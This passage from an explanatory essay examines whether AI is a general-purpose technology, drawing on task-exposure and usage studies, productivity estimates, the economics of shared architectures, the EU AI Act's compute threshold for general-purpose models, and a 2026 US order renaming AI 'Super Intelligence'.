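Another approach is to estimate how much of people's work a technology could affect. For *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), whose title plays on the abbreviation for "general-purpose technology", Eloundou and colleagues took tasks from a US government database of occupations. People and GPT-4 rated whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. The paper estimated that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected. A language model alone could make about 15% of all tasks much faster, and adding software built on such models raised the share to between 47% and 56%. Most of the potential therefore depended on products that others had yet to build, as one would expect from the innovation-spawning criterion.

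Exposure is an estimate of what could happen. Handa and colleagues at Anthropic measured actual use in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) by matching millions of conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, to the same database. People used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations, but for at least three quarters in only about 4%. Programming and writing made up nearly half of all use. The sample covers one company's users, and a conversation about a task does not show that the user worked in that occupation or was doing the task for work.

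AI use was less widespread among companies. In mid-2025, about 9% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. The question covered machine learning and voice recognition as well as chatbots, so it too measured use of AI as a broad category.

Calvino, Haerle and Liu reviewed the early evidence in a 2025 OECD paper and concluded that generative AI appears to have the characteristics of a general-purpose technology. Evidence of economic effects was harder to find. Also in 2025, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to administrative records and found that chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time but had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours. Their data ended in 2024, and models have improved a great deal since.

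Electricity took decades to raise productivity, so supporters of the claim that AI is a general-purpose technology can argue that AI may too. This makes the claim hard to test, because a technology that will never transform the economy might look much the same in its first few years. So far, the evidence that AI is pervasive and improving is stronger than the evidence that other industries are using it to reinvent what they do.

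### The cost of using a vision model

Computer vision shows that technical success may reveal little about economic effects. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg and colleagues asked which visual tasks would be worth automating. One example is a small bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients by eye takes about 6% of their time, so a perfect system would save 5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year, much less than it would cost to develop and maintain. They estimated that only 23% of the US wages paid for visual tasks that computers could do went to tasks worth automating at the costs of the time.

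Daron Acemoglu used this figure to estimate the effect of AI on productivity as a whole. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he took about 20% of tasks as exposed to AI, assumed that 23% of those would be profitable to automate within ten years, and put the average cost saving at about 14.4%:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

This is a gain of roughly 0.66% over a decade, which is very small for a general-purpose technology. The estimate is sensitive to each factor, and applying a figure for vision to every kind of task is questionable. The estimate also leaves out most of what new inventions would add, though in the economists' account the largest gains come from these inventions.

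The bakery's costs could fall without any change in architecture. If a general chatbot can already recognise mouldy fruit in a photograph, the owner needs only a camera and a subscription, not a specially trained system. This saving comes from sharing a trained model. The 2020 Vision Transformer shared only its design with language models, so a company with a new visual task still had to collect labelled examples and fine-tune the model on them.

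### Why architecture is neither necessary nor sufficient

A list in the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) includes the steam engine, semiconductors, the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering. The instances of some of these share a physical design. But the factory system is a way of organising work and chemical engineering is a body of methods, so a general-purpose technology does not need a common design.

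A common design isn't sufficient either. In the 1990s and early 2000s, researchers used support vector machines, an older type of learning algorithm, to sort news articles, read handwritten digits and classify tumours by their gene activity. The algorithm worked on many kinds of data, much as the transformer does, but few economists would class it with electricity as a general-purpose technology.

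### How improvements spread between fields

A shared architecture could still affect how quickly AI meets the economists' criteria. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's account, improving a general-purpose technology makes it more worthwhile to invent new applications, which in turn make further improvements more worthwhile. When applications share an architecture, work done for one can directly benefit the others.

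Suppose, using invented figures, that a faster way of computing attention costs $3 million to develop and saves $1 million a year in each field that uses it. The work pays for itself in three years if only translation uses attention, but in about seven months if speech, images, video and robotics use it too. FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues published in 2022, is a real example of a faster method. It gives the same results as ordinary attention without storing the full table of scores in the chip's main memory, so it is useful whether the tokens came from words or image patches.

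Design improvements spread less reliably. For example, adding language-model refinements to ViT-5 produced mixed results. The benefit of sharing one architecture also depends on what would have happened without it, since convolutional networks share chips, optimisers and much of their software with transformers. An economist would need to know how much faster AI has improved because so many fields use one architecture, but nobody seems to have measured this.

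### The European definition

The European Union's AI Act applies special rules to "general-purpose AI models". Article 3 defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can become part of many other products. The definition excludes models used only for research before their release. It mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data as a typical case, but does not mention transformers or any other architecture.

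These criteria are hard to apply because the Act doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a simpler test. As the Commission's *General FAQ* explains, a model generally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text. The Commission had considered a threshold of 10²² in a working paper, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two documents, *EU Commission* (2025).

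The formula C = 6ND, which the scaling studies also used, gives a rough idea of what the threshold means. A model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion training tokens, one of the guidelines' examples in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, needs

6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² = 7.5 × 10²² operations

and falls just short. Another example has only 1 billion weights but trained for 370,000 hours of chip time, or about 6.5 × 10²³ operations, and so exceeds the threshold. Compute is a rough substitute for ability, and in this case it ranks the smaller model higher.

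*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that a model below the threshold may still qualify as general-purpose, and one above it may not, depending on whether it shows "significant generality", which remains undefined. Weather models would likely be excluded, as would models that can only transcribe speech, even though they generate text.

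### An image classifier and a multimodal model

The table applies the test to models a company might offer in the EU. The last row describes a hypothetical chatbot model that uses 100 billion weights per token and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text and images. The figures for ViT-22B and Transfusion are estimates from C = 6ND.

| Model | Training operations | Generates language, or images or video from text? | General-purpose under the guidelines? |
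|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14, image classifier | 4.3 × 10²¹ | No | No |
| ViT-22B, image classifier | About 4 × 10²³ | No | No |
| Transfusion, 7 billion weights | About 8 × 10²² | Yes | Not by the test, but possibly by the definition |
| Hypothetical multimodal chatbot | 9 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes |

The largest model in the 2020 experiment used about a twentieth of the threshold. ViT-22B used about four times the threshold, but it only classifies photographs, so it fails the test's other requirement. The hypothetical chatbot clearly qualifies. It also comes close to 10²⁵ operations. Above that level, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model may count as a systemic risk and its developer has further duties. The chatbot may well contain a Vision Transformer as its image encoder, so the same kind of network can be part of a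 regulated general-purpose model or, on its own, fall outside that category.

The test gives language more weight than other modalities because, in the Commission's view, language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason to a greater extent than any other modality. A model that produces words is therefore more likely to count as general than one that labels pictures, even if both are transformers. The test treats a text-to-image model the same whether it uses a convolutional U-Net or a diffusion transformer.

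DINOv3 is harder to classify because its largest encoder can support many visual tasks. An explanatory passage in the AI Act suggests that models with at least a billion weights and large-scale self-supervised training should count as general. DINOv3 fits that description, with 6.7 billion weights, but it fails the Commission's test because it generates neither language nor pictures. A regulator who wanted to count it as general would have to argue from the Act's definition.

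Other parts of the Act can still apply to an image classifier. They regulate AI systems by their use, which is in line with Bender and Hanna's approach. Surveillance software, for example, may face strict requirements or a ban.

### From "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"

The US government has changed the name it uses for artificial intelligence without changing the legal definition. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in their correspondence, reports and websites. The stated reason is that the new name better conveys the technology's promise and rapid progress.

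Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the executive order defines "super intelligence" as whatever an existing statute calls artificial intelligence. That statute covers machine-based systems that "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives set by people. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a law firm's analysis, confirms that federal law covers the same technologies as before unless Congress amends it. Existing regulations and contracts also keep their wording.

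Outside government, "superintelligence" usually means an intellect far beyond human ability in almost every field. Under the order, the term also covers a Vision Transformer that sorts photographs, or a simple statistical formula that recommends whether to approve a loan. The statute doesn't require a system to be general, to use a neural network or even to learn from data.

Agencies have adopted the name "Super Intelligence" unevenly. The Department of Homeland Security now calls its list of AI applications the "Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory" (Schlangen, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Has a New Name*). The State Department extended the change to emails, speeches and job titles but preserved legal language and historical records, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). Giella found that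 half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" still had "AI" in their names. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep the old term.

The episode supports Bender's view that people choose such names partly for promotion. It also shows that a legal category can stay the same under a new name, because the statute defines systems by what they do. That may change, since the order also told the president's science adviser to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence, with a deadline of 28 November according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu of California expects Congress to reserve the term for language models at or near superhuman ability. Such a law would create a much smaller category and exclude almost every image classifier.
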